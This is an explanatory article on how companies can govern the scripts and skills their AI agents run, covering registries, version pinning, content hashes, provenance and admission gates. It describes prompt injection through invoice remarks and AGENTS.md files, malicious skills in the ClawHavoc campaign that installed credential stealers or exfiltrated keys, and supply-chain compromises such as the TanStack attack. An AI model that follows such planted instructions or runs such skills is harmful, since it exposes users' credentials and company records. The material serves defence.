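# Governing AI agents that execute scripts: registries, least privilege, script scanning, sandboxing and rollback

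## What are agent-run scripts, and why do they need governing?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file reader, a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in several steps. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its tools, carries out the requests it writes and returns the results, which the model uses to decide its next step. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw are products of this kind. An agent with a command line can run scripts, which are short programs in a language such as Python or Bash, and a script can do most of what a person at the same keyboard could do.

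Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* points out that having a model sort a list by generating text costs far more than running an ordinary sorting program, and that code behaves the same way each time. For these reasons, companies give agents ready-made scripts with written instructions for using them, usually packaged together as a skill.

A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format. The file starts with a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also include scripts, reference documents and templates.

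A finance department might have a skill named invoice-check. Its SKILL.md explains how the department reconciles supplier invoices. Its one script reads a folder of invoices, compares them with the company's ledger and writes a report of the differences. With an extra command-line option, the script also posts corrections to the ledger. A mistaken correction is more serious than a mistake in the report, because it goes into the company's books rather than just wasting someone's afternoon.

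### From a request to a running script

When the agent starts, the harness copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the text the model receives before any user request. According to the specification, this takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). An agent can therefore have many skills installed without filling its context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once.

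An accountant now asks the agent to check October's invoices. The model compares the task with the descriptions and, if invoice-check seems to fit, requests SKILL.md from the harness, which adds the whole file to the context. If the instructions mention further files, such as a note on foreign currencies, the model reads those only when the task requires them. No separate program confirms that the skill fits the task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a security analysis of the format, that the model chooses a skill by interpreting a description that the skill's author wrote, and that no mechanism ensures the instructions match that description.

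The model then writes a command that names the script, the folder and the month, and the harness passes it to the operating system. The script's code does not have to enter the model's context; only its output comes back. Anthropic presents this as a way to save context, since a script can extract the fields from a long PDF form without the model reading the script or the form. It also means that the model acts on the results of a program it has not read. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill that offered to convert GIF images. The agent received harmless output while the script downloaded the MedusaLocker ransomware and encrypted the user's files.

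A script's access depends on where the harness runs it. On an ordinary desktop installation, it starts with the rights of the logged-in user (ambient authority, in the security literature), so invoice-check could open the payroll folder if the accountant can. Li and colleagues stress that products differ. The same skill runs in isolation on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full rights under Claude Code, unless the user turns on the isolation modes that Claude Code has since added. A general claim about whether skills are sandboxed is therefore of little use unless it specifies the product and its settings.

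Agents also write scripts themselves. If the accountant asks which suppliers have raised their prices since spring, and invoice-check has no script for that, the model can write thirty lines of Python and the harness can run them seconds later. Somebody can read, test and approve a bundled script in advance, and it can still be the same a month later. Nobody can review a script in advance if the agent writes it only when it is needed, and the agent may write a different one the next time it gets the same question. The controls that apply to such a script are therefore those that act immediately before or during its run. The two kinds overlap somewhat, because a bundled script may download code when it starts, and advance review does not cover that code.

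### How far skills have spread

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms had adopted it by 22 October 2026, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. People had published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times.

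The last two figures cover seven months and come from one public directory, skills.sh, according to Jones in *Agent Skills*, an article for the foundation that now hosts the standard. They leave out whatever companies keep private, and installations are not the same as users. Li and colleagues report that attackers have also used automated accounts to inflate the download counts of malicious skills. Even if the true figures are much lower, this is a great deal of other people's code and instructions, and installing it takes very little effort. Vercel's *Introducing skills, the open agent skills ecosystem*, which announced the directory, gives a single command for it, much like the one a programmer uses to add a software package.

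Inside companies, the people who write skills are often not programmers, and an accountant could well have written invoice-check. Jones describes an internal marketplace at the payments company Block, where engineers share hundreds of skills. Jones also describes a scheme at Brainlabs that lets employees in any job submit a skill through Notion, an office application. A person reviews each skill before it reaches colleagues' agents.

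Also on 22 October, Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had set up the year before. The gift covers the name, logo, web domain and GitHub organisation. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) now hosts ten projects, including OpenSandbox, Alibaba's platform for running AI-related code in isolation. At the handover, versioned releases of the standard and security guidance for people who write and install skills were still proposals on Anthropic's roadmap, so for now a company that adopts the format has to supply most of the rules itself.

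### Four sources of harm

Much of the trouble with skills doesn't involve an attacker. A well-meaning but careless author might make invoice-check search the whole shared drive because that was quicker to write than asking for a folder, or let it overwrite last month's report. Language models that write skills sometimes invent the names of software packages, and Li and colleagues cite skills whose instructions called for packages that did not exist until attackers registered the names. Carelessness is probably more common than malice. When the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from one marketplace, 534 had at least one critical problem, while its reviewers confirmed malicious content in 76.

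A sound script can also do damage if the agent calls it with the wrong inputs. Nguyen (2026), in *How to Run Scripts Safely for AI Agent*, an article promoting a commercial agent platform, lists the wrong script, file path and parameter as possible errors. For example, the agent might run invoice-check on the ledger of a sister company with a similar name, or add the posting option when the accountant asked only for a report. Reading the code in advance would not catch either mistake, because the script itself works as its author intended.

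Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Invoices are well suited to this because they come from outside the company. A supplier, or an impostor, could write in the remarks field that the bank details have changed and that the agent should correct the ledger at once. If the script's report quotes the remarks, that sentence enters the model's context next to the department's own instructions. An accountant would recognise that a supplier had written it, but the model receives both as text, and Li and colleagues argue that the skill format contains nothing to mark the difference. They contrast skills, which have only one channel, with databases, where a programmer can send the query and the values to look up separately, so that a value never becomes part of the query.

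This also happens outside the laboratory, or close to it. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes agents that ran malware because of text in an AGENTS.md file, where developers leave standing instructions for agents. Li and colleagues also classify it as direct prompt injection when a skill's author puts hostile instructions in SKILL.md itself.

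That last case is close to the malicious skill, whose author means harm from the start. Such a skill does not need to exploit a software flaw, because it can use the agent's own files, command line and logged-in sessions, as explained by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A malicious invoice-check could reconcile invoices correctly for a year while sending a stranger a copy of the ledger every month.

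### ClawHavoc

The best-documented case of malicious skills comes from early 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had quickly become very popular, and its public marketplace, ClawHub, let anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old publish a skill. According to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by the response team of a Chinese security company, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers released 386 malicious skills.

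The security company Koi disclosed and named the campaign the next day. It had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 5 February, Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Antiy CERT searched the marketplace's whole history, and its samples include skills that Koi had separated from the main campaign. The larger figure, which people usually quote, is therefore better read as the number of malicious skills that had ever passed through ClawHub than as the output of one group. By 16 February, Koi's count had reached 824, in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

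Most of these skills did their damage through their documentation. SKILL.md contained hundreds of plausible lines and, under a heading such as "Prerequisites", an instruction to install a helper program first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot scan. Mac users got a terminal command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, server login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

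A few skills hid the attack in a script. Koi found two tools for a betting market whose search function looked genuine. But a line around the 180th gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. Another skill posed as a weather assistant and sent out the file where OpenClaw kept its keys for paid AI services.

The two methods call for different defences. Isolating the scripts would have limited what the market tools and the weather assistant could reach. Isolation does not protect an employee who pastes the command into an ordinary terminal, so the company has to decide beforehand which skills its staff can install.

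ClawHub's operators removed most of the packages, but 60 from one uploader were still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. OpenClaw's founder added a reporting button that hides a skill once three users have flagged it. Antiy CERT called this necessary but far from sufficient, and later events bear that out. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a family of credential-stealing skills on skills.sh that reached 1.7 million downloads in the summer. The attackers had cloned existing skills and added the malicious code later. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported another batch for OpenClaw. At the end of that month, *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reported that 487 public code repositories still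 carried the malware from a campaign of fake "improved" skills.

### The controls

Nguyen's answer is to govern skills as software assets, with a set of controls that security researchers propose in much the same form. Nguyen offers no measurements of how well they work. For invoice-check they would look like this:

- A skill registry records that invoice-check exists, who owns it and which version the company has approved.
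- Version control keeps the skill's history, and pinning fixes each installation to the exact version that passed review.
- Least privilege gives the script the invoice folder and the ledger, and leaves payroll out of its reach.
- Scanning looks for danger in the skill before approval, by examining its files or by running it in a test environment.
- A sandbox limits which files, networks, credentials and computing resources the script can reach while it runs.
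- Runtime policy checks an action at the moment the agent attempts it, and can hold a ledger correction until a person approves it.
- Structured logs record which version ran, with which inputs and to what effect, in fixed fields that a machine can search.
- Rollback returns the skill to an earlier version, or the ledger to an earlier state, and the first of these does not bring about the second.

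## How does an organisation know which scripts its agents can run?

When researchers disclose a campaign such as ClawHavoc, a company's security team has to find out whether anyone installed one of the campaign's skills, and on which machines. This requires a skill registry and a way to compare it with what is on the machines. The open skill format provides neither. Atlan's *What Is an Agent Skills Registry?* points out that the format defines no publication process, approval workflow or installation method.

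### What a record contains

A spreadsheet is enough to begin with. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, judges that a single team with fewer than ten skills needs only a table, a shared code repository and a review checklist. Trent's table has columns for a skill's tools and data access, its approval limits, a named owner, its source and hash, and the date of its last review. A somewhat fuller record for invoice-check might look like this:

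| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | invoice-check 2.3.0 |
| Business owner | The head of accounts payable, by name |
| Technical owner | A developer in the finance systems team, by name |
| Approved uses | Report differences between invoices and ledger; post corrections only after a person approves them |
| Scripts included | One Python script, with its content hash |
| Permissions | Read the invoice folder and the ledger; write reports; write to the ledger only with the posting option; no internet access |
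| Data scope | Supplier names, bank details and amounts; no payroll data |
| Risk tier | High, because the script can change the company's books |
| Approval status | Approved for the finance department |
| Last review | 3 November 2026: scan, and a named reviewer's reading of every file in version 2.3.0 |

Each script has two owners because few people can take responsibility for both its purpose and its code. The head of accounts payable can decide whether a script should post corrections, but probably can't judge a change to the code.

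A complete record doesn't show that anyone has examined the skill. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, collected all 65,175 listings on ClawHub in June 2026. Of these, 99.82% named an owner and 99.51% had at least one automated review status, but 77.86% had no stars or comments from users. A star shows only that someone clicked on it. Xiong and Zhang suggest that registries show which version a review covered, when it happened, and whether the status comes from a metadata check, an automated scan or a person. The last row of the table follows that advice.

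The permissions row needs checking too. Unit 42 found that most skills behave differently from what they declare, mainly because of sloppy documentation. A reviewer should therefore work out the permissions from the files instead of copying the author's description. Listing permissions in the row also doesn't limit the script, which on an ordinary desktop still runs with all the accountant's rights.

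### From submission to retirement

The author of a skill first submits its folder. In the registry sold by JFrog, whose main business is storing and distributing software packages, the author can ask an agent to publish it. According to JFrog's *Get Started with the Skills Registry*, the software checks the folder's structure, packages it and sends it for scanning. The form has fields only for an identifier, a version number and a short description, so the organisation using it has to collect owners' names and approved uses itself. For invoice-check, the technical owner would sign the submission and thereby accept responsibility for maintaining the script.

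Nobody signs the scan, but the record should keep its result, or note that it didn't finish. Corgea's *Launch Week Day 2*, which announced another commercial registry, lists "failed" as a separate state from pending, approved and rejected. "Failed" means that the review could not be completed and somebody has to follow it up. Without such a state, a skill whose scan crashed could easily be mistaken for one that passed.

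A person then reviews the skill, and their approval covers only that version. Trent's checklist has the reviewer read every file, compare the scripts with the stated purpose, and look for hidden instructions, unexpected network calls, embedded passwords and signs of data theft. It also requires a reviewer who is not the author. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that abilities can be more dangerous in combination, such as reading files and using the network, and that data can also leave through the agent's replies. A reviewer of invoice-check would soon find the posting option, and might ask why the report has to quote the suppliers' remarks.

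The business owner signs the approval because it is a decision about use, not code. Whoever is responsible for the ledger should also sign, since invoice-check can change it. The work can be divided differently, and in a small company one person may hold several of these roles, as long as authors don't approve their own skills.

The registry's administrator signs the release. According to Anthropic, when an organisation's owner uploads a skill to Claude, every member receives it at once, switched on by default, although members can switch it off and Enterprise plans can limit it to certain groups. A mistake in the skill would reach members just as quickly. Glean, whose workplace assistant also uses skills, lets administrators try a skill with a small test group first. For invoice-check, the group might be two accountants during one month-end.

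Trent recommends reviewing unused skills every quarter and immediately removing any skill that loses its owner. At each review, the two owners would confirm that the uses, permissions and data in the record are still correct. To retire a skill, the business owner signs it off and the administrator withdraws the entry and any credentials the script had. Companies often seem to neglect this last step. In a survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, only 21% reported a formal process for decommissioning agents.

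### A list or a gate

If the registry is only a list, an employee can still install an unlisted skill, and the agent will load it. To prevent this, the harness (or a program attached to it) must check the registry and block any unapproved skill.

Some harnesses can restrict where skills come from. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a setting that lets a company restrict Copilot plugins, which can contain skills, to marketplaces it has named. The setting controls plugin installation, so a skill folder that somebody copies in by hand needs a different check.

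JFrog's product checks each skill when it is installed and again when an agent tries to use it. Suppose the finance department publishes invoice-check 2.4.0. JFrog's scanner examines it, which usually takes a few minutes. During the scan, nobody can install the skill, and an agent that tries to use it gets a message saying that the scan is still running and the user should try again shortly. If the scanner finds the skill suspicious or malicious, installation remains blocked.

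The company's policies can stop the skill even after a clean scan. According to JFrog's *Manage Skill Policies*, an allow-list identifies a skill by name, version and location. If the finance list still has only version 2.3.0, the agent refuses to run 2.4.0. It shows the accountant the names of the skill and each policy it violates, with a reason such as "Version is not on the project allow-list". The accountant can then ask for an exception.

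JFrog's *Govern the Skills Registry* describes four gaps in its controls. No policy blocks anything until an administrator turns on a preview setting. People with one role can use unknown skills without any scan or policy check. If a repository has no scanner attached, its unscanned skills remain installable indefinitely. Cursor also loads a skill's full text into the conversation as soon as the skill is available, even if JFrog then blocks it, so JFrog advises users to start a new chat. This last gap matters because most ClawHavoc skills did their damage through the text of SKILL.md, and the instructions in a blocked skill of that type could still reach the model.

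Cisco's DefenseClaw watches the folders where skills are stored and checks each new skill, including any that someone copied in by hand. According to Cisco's *Admission gate*, it checks the skill against the company's block and allow lists, scans it, and then accepts it, records a warning or rejects it. It can also move a rejected skill's folder into quarantine. Because the folder is already on the disk when the check begins, an agent could in principle load the skill before the check is complete.

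An allow-list entry never overrides a block in JFrog's product. In Cisco's, it can exempt a skill from automatic enforcement, although the scan result stays in the audit trail, so a hasty approval does more harm there. Cisco has a separate verdict for when the scanner is missing or has failed, but doesn't specify whether the skill can then run. A company should test that case before it relies on the gate.

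### Skills that nobody registered

Ray (2026) explains in *Dev Machine Guard Now Inventories AI Agent Skills on Developer Machines* that a skill can arrive through a one-line install command, a copy of a code repository or a zip file from a colleague. None of these leaves a record with the company. Device-management software misses skills because it lists applications, and a skill is only a folder. Borah (2026) adds in *5 Claude Agent Skills Risks Every CISO Should Know* that employees who never use a command line can add a skill on claude.ai with one click.

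The surveys from 2026 cover unknown agents but not unknown skills. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% were highly confident that they could see what was running. They found these agents most often in internal automation and scripting environments. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents. A survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals for Microsoft put the share of employees who had used unsanctioned agents for work at 29%. Organisations probably know even less about skills, since a company that knows about every agent may still not know which skills each one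 has loaded.

The security chief of Zscaler, a security company, described in Expert Insights' *Do You Know What Skills Your AI Agents Are Installing?* how a developer installed OpenClaw on a development machine as an experiment. A week later it was running in the organisation's build pipeline, the automated system that assembles and releases its software, and nobody could explain how it had got there.

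A company has to search its machines to find unregistered skills. Dev Machine Guard, from the security company StepSecurity, searches code repositories, installed plugins and the folders where agents keep their skills. According to StepSecurity's documentation, the resulting table lists the devices that have each skill, the agents that can load it, its source, and whether it contains scripts or commands that run automatically. Staff can export the table and compare it with the registry. A skill that appears only on the machines needs an owner and a review, or it must be removed. If a skill appears only in the registry, it may no longer be in use and is a candidate for retirement.

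The comparison will also turn up different copies of the same skill. If two of fourteen laptops report a different content hash for invoice-check, somebody has edited it or missed an update, and a person has to work out which copy is right. But the hash covers only SKILL.md, so it would not change if an accountant edited the script to always post corrections and left the instructions alone. The security team also learns little from a source marked "local", because the employee could have written the skill or downloaded it by hand.

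Searching laptops misses agents that run elsewhere. Some sessions of Anthropic's Cowork run on virtual machines that don't have the organisation's device policy, although claude.ai itself applies the organisation's lists of allowed and blocked marketplaces. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore argues that governance has to cover every place where employees create agents, and that adding newly found agents to a list is not enough.

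### The registry as a target

An attacker who controls one entry in a registry that employees trust can reach everyone who installs it, and the simplest attack exploits names. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to install popular skills by name. Some models produced the name of a skill that didn't exist, in up to 100% of attempts for certain skills, and an attacker could have registered that name. A harness largely avoids this if it accepts only names from the company's registry and doesn't search a public marketplace when it finds no match.

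A name can also change hands. The public marketplaces skills.sh and SkillsDirectory list skills stored on GitHub, and their installation tools fetch the files from there. If the owner of a GitHub account renames it, an outsider can sometimes register the old name and put something else at the same address. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied 238,180 skills and found 121 that pointed to seven repositories open to such a takeover. They reserved the account names to keep attackers out. The exposure was modest, since the most popular of these skills on skills.sh had 2,032 downloads and the median had 25, but a company's registry has the same weakness if it stores links instead of files. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces distribute the files themselves and retire old names. Even when an owner legitimately hands over a skill, the company should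 treat it as a new submission, because it had trusted the skill partly on the strength of its previous owner.

Li and colleagues explain that someone who takes over a trusted publisher's account can send malicious updates under that publisher's name, through the channel that users already rely on. This can also happen inside a company. In JFrog's registry, anyone who can write to a project's skill repository can publish there, so a thief with a developer's key could release a new version of invoice-check. If publishing a version also approved it, it would go straight to the accountants. A second person should therefore approve each version from a separate account.

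Publisher accounts can also help defenders find malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, includes 703 from ClawHub, and two accounts published 569 of them. So one confirmed malicious skill is a good reason to re-examine everything else from the same account.

"Curated" marketplaces offer less protection than the word implies. Some are lists of links whose curators read names and descriptions but don't open the files. Popular skills can also be malicious, and Li and colleagues cite one that reached the top of its category before anyone noticed it was malicious. In June 2026, the security firm AIR promoted a harmless test skill through a popular marketplace and, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, claimed to have reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026)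 cautions that the number comes only from AIR, which was about to launch its own marketplace, but accepts that stars and a clean scan were enough to make the skill look trustworthy.

### Does central approval drive people around it?

An accountant who has to wait three weeks for permission to use a short script may be tempted to copy the folder from a colleague. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, which draws on the company's own experience, warns that too few guardrails lead to sprawl and exposed data, and that too many stifle employees' ideas. The warning is plausible, but the surveys don't show that strict approval drives people to unregistered tools. Many of the unknown agents may come from companies that had no approval process.

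Delay is still a real problem. ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days, and if a company's registry grew at a similar rate, the same reviewers would soon have half as much time for each skill. The usual remedy is a faster route to approval for some skills. Tech Edition's *JFrog and NVIDIA target governance gap in enterprise AI agents* describes a scheme from the two companies in which checks become stricter as a skill moves from a team's experiment to use across the company. JFrog already does something similar with requests to use blocked software packages. According to its *Configure Waiver Handling in Policy*, a company can grant such requests automatically where the impact is low, send them to a named group, or not allow them at all.

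Deciding which skills should get a faster review is harder. Exempting every skill without scripts would remove most skills from the review queue, since Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in only 12% to 16% of the skills from three of their four sources (on ClawHub it was 44%). But instructions alone can do harm, as ClawHavoc showed. Xiong and Zhang found wording that suggested at least one privileged ability, such as running commands or reading credentials, in 85% of the ClawHub skills they could evaluate. Because their method matches patterns in text, the figure is weak evidence of how many skills are dangerous, but it does show that the absence of scripts is a poor test for low risk.

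It makes more sense to base the review on what the agent needs to follow the skill. A skill that only rewrites text the user pastes in, and needs no files, commands or network, could be approved with a clean scan and its owner's signature. invoice-check would not qualify, but its author could move the posting option into a separate skill. The reporting skill would still need a reviewer because it reads confidential data, but a much shorter review would be enough. The accountants could then have their report while the posting skill waited for a full review.

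## How can an organisation be sure the approved version is the one that runs?

The head of accounts payable approved invoice-check 2.3.0 in November. The copy on an accountant's laptop in December has the same name and version number, but somebody may have edited it, or an automatic update may have replaced it. To check, the organisation needs an authoritative copy of the approved files and a way to compare other copies with it.

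### The repository

Software teams keep the authoritative copy in a repository, usually managed with the program Git, which saves each change as a commit, a snapshot of the whole folder with its author, date and a link to the previous commit. A developer who wants to change invoice-check proposes the change separately from the main copy, and a reviewer sees which lines differ before accepting it. On GitHub, a file named CODEOWNERS assigns files to people, and a setting can block a change until one of them approves it. The head of accounts payable could own SKILL.md, which contains the department's rules, and the developer the script. When the team is satisfied, it marks one commit as release 2.3.0 and submits that release to the registry.

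Code review protects a release only if nobody can bypass it. On 1 June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to push malicious commits to several of the company's repositories. According to Unit 42, these were "orphan" commits, which have no link to the existing history, and they bypassed code review. The attacker then triggered Red Hat's automated workflows, which published at least 32 infected packages. A company's release process should therefore accept commits only from the reviewed main branch.

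### Version numbers, commits and hashes

Somebody types a skill's version number by hand, so two different folders can both be labelled "2.3.0". The Agent Skills specification treats the number as optional free text in a metadata section, and it has no field for a hash, a signature or a list of dependencies. The specification itself had no version number as of 23 October 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation*. Anthropic had proposed numbered releases, but there was no timetable for them. Until they exist, a company can identify which edition of the format a skill follows only by that edition's date.

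A Git tag is a name attached to a commit, and someone with enough rights can later move it to a different commit. The same tag then leads to different code, which Astro's documentation for Rosie, a tool that installs skills, calls "silent supply-chain drift". A commit identifier is safer because Git computes it from the snapshot and its history, so changed files produce a new identifier. In April, GitHub (2026) introduced commands that can pin a skill to a tag or a commit and that offer publishers "immutable" releases, which even administrators can't alter afterwards. The commands are still in preview, according to the manual page for GitHub's *gh skill*.

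A commit identifier identifies what is in the repository, which may differ from what is on the laptop. GitHub's tool stores a fingerprint of the source folder in the installed skill and compares it with the repository when the user asks for updates. This catches a change at the source even if the author forgot to raise the version number. It might not catch an edit to the script on the laptop, because the stored fingerprint would stay the same.

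To catch that edit, a program on the laptop has to compute a content hash from the files on the disk and compare it with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of everything installed. In a lockfile format documented by the developer mysticmind, each skill's entry has a SHA-256 hash over the path and contents of every file in its folder. SHA-256 is a standard function, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different inputs give the same result. The calculation doesn't involve Git, so it still works if the repository has moved or disappeared. But the tool writes this lockfile only for skills installed in a project, not for those installed for the user's whole account.

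### One changed line

Suppose the approved script contains the first of these lines, and an accountant who is tired of typing the posting option changes it to the second:

```python
post_corrections = args.post
post_corrections = True
```

The script now posts corrections on every run. SKILL.md is unchanged, and the version number is still 2.3.0.

When the company approved the skill, the registry computed the folder's hash, which began with 7d41c0, and stored it in the record. The next time the agent requests invoice-check, the loader (the part of the harness that reads skills) computes the hash again before any of the skill's text reaches the model. The new hash begins with e92b5f, so the loader blocks the skill, alerts the accountant that the folder differs from the approved one, and reports the mismatch to the security team.

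The two hashes look unrelated even though only one line changed, so they don't show what the change was. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would have caused the same refusal. To find the changed line, the technical owner has to compare the laptop's copy with the one in the repository. Meanwhile, the accountant can reinstall the approved copy.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes an installer that recomputes each hash and stops if one doesn't match. That check happens during installation, so it would miss later edits. The loader in the example checks before every run, and it should also run the script from a copy that nobody can change between the check and the run.

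The stored hash needs protection too. If it sits in a lockfile on the laptop, whoever changes the script can also change the hash. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a second hash over the whole list. This would reveal a careless edit, but a competent attacker could recompute it. The installer in *A Deterministic Control Plane* adds a code to its lockfile that requires a secret key, which is stronger if the attacker can't get the key. For most companies, the easiest solution is probably to keep the expected hash in the registry, where accountants can read it but not change it.

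### Signatures and provenance

A matching hash shows that two sets of files are identical. If the skill comes from outside the company, somebody also has to verify its source. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, recommends that every skill carry its author's digital signature. The author signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Provenance adds a signed record of how a package was built. The build service writes the record, which names the source repository and the workflow (the automated procedure) that built the package. The main framework for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts).

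| Evidence | What it proves if valid | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The files are identical to those that somebody recorded earlier | Who made them |
| Signature | Someone with a particular private key signed exactly these files | Whether that person was the rightful owner of the key |
| Provenance | A particular build service produced the files from the named source and workflow | Whether the maintainers intended the code that went into the build |

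None of them proves that the content is safe. An honest author can sign a script that deletes the wrong folder, and events in 2026 showed that malware can have valid provenance.

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications, distributed through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package versions under 42 TanStack names. SLSA (2026), the project behind the framework, has explained how they did it. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of the project's workflows automatically ran code from that proposal with the rights of the main repository, and the code planted altered files in a cache, a temporary store that the release workflow also used. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded those files. Code in them read a short-lived token from the machine's memory, and the attackers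 used the token to publish to npm as TanStack.

The provenance records correctly named the repository, workflow and branch that had produced the packages. But the packages contained what GitLab's advisory describes as credential-stealing malware, which spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. Grafana Labs was also affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concluded that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and had not reached customers' production systems.

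According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Level 2, although several reports stated that the malicious packages had met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing credentials, which SLSA argues would have blocked the attack's route through the cache. These requirements would not have helped against malicious source code, because an isolated service would still build it.

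The infected Red Hat packages had valid provenance too. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another tool, all with valid provenance (Socket, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another case in September. Valid provenance is therefore a poor reason to shorten a review.

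Provenance is still worth checking because someone who registers a package under a misleading name can't produce a record that points to the genuine repository. SLSA also suggests asking for evidence that each change passed review, which could have exposed the Red Hat commits. It also suggests raising an alarm when a failed workflow publishes something; both TanStack runs that released malware had failed.

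Npm now offers a more direct obstacle called staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. A token stolen from a workflow is therefore not enough to release the new version. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that staged publishing is optional and that projects have adopted it unevenly.

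Most skills are easier to check than these packages because they have no build step. The released folder should match the folder in the reviewed commit, and the registry can compare the two file by file. For a skill written inside the company, that comparison is more useful than a provenance record.

### What pinning the skill leaves unpinned

The hash covers only the skill's folder. Suppose invoice-check's script installs a library for reading PDF files by name, without specifying a version. The script then gets whatever version the public registry offers that day, along with its dependencies. The skill's hash could be identical in October and December even though the accountants ran different code. If an attacker had taken over the library in between, every check on the skill itself would still pass.

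The format does little to prevent this. It advises authors to make scripts self-contained or document what the scripts need, but this documentation is ordinary prose. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) contrasts this with package managers such as npm, which track each package's dependencies and lock their versions. A single skill can also call several package managers, each with its own safety settings. GitHub (2026) announced that npm version 12 would by default no longer run scripts during installation or fetch dependencies from arbitrary web addresses, but those settings do not affect a Python library that the same skill installs.

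To pin the libraries as well, the developer can add a second lockfile to the skill's folder, listing every library, including indirect ones, with its exact version and hash. Python's installer, pip, can reject anything that doesn't match the list, and the skill's own hash protects the list because it is inside the folder. The developer can also copy the libraries themselves into the folder. Either way, somebody has to keep checking them for security flaws, since the old versions will otherwise stay there indefinitely. *SoK* recommends keeping a map of each skill's dependencies to help with this. A security team that reads about an attack like TanStack's can then identify the affected skills within minutes.

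Instructions can also tell the agent to read a web page, whose owner can change it at any time. The Next Web reported that AIR changed the remote content its test skill relied on after scanners had approved the skill. If the page rarely changes, the author can save a copy in the skill's folder, where a reviewer can read it and the hash covers it. Rosie does something similar for outside documentation and pins it to an exact commit. Astro considers such documents riskier than skills, because their authors didn't write them as input for an agent. A page that has to be current, such as a list of exchange rates, can't be pinned, so the agent's access has to be narrow enough that a false page can do little harm.

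The model running a skill can also change. *Towards an Agent Operating System* cites an evaluation in which using a skill with an unsuitable model worsened task performance by 15%. A company that tested invoice-check with one model should therefore record that model and repeat the test when the harness switches to another.

### Updates that ask for more

Many harnesses update skills automatically at the next launch, often without a new approval prompt when the new version requires more access. For example, the release note for version 2.3.1 of invoice-check might mention only a rounding error, while its SKILL.md adds curl, a program that can send data over the internet, to the "allowed-tools" field. The specification defines this experimental field as a list of tools approved in advance, and support for it varies. In a harness that supports it, the agent could then run curl without anyone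 having approved the change. The same can happen when an update requires an additional password or access key.

Pinning prevents such surprises, which is why *SoK* recommends it over following the "latest" version. But GitHub's tool skips pinned skills when it installs updates, so they also miss fixes. Somebody has to propose each new version. The registry can help by comparing the permissions of the old and new versions and sending any increase to a reviewer, however small the change in the version number.

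### How long to wait

A company can also wait before adopting a new version. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project uses, has by default ignored releases less than three days old. Attackers want as many people as possible to install a malicious release before anyone notices, and a delay gives scanners and researchers time to find it. Waiting three days for a new feature is also less disruptive than recovering from an attack. After the TanStack attack, Socket advised affected developers to replace all their secret keys and tokens, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*.

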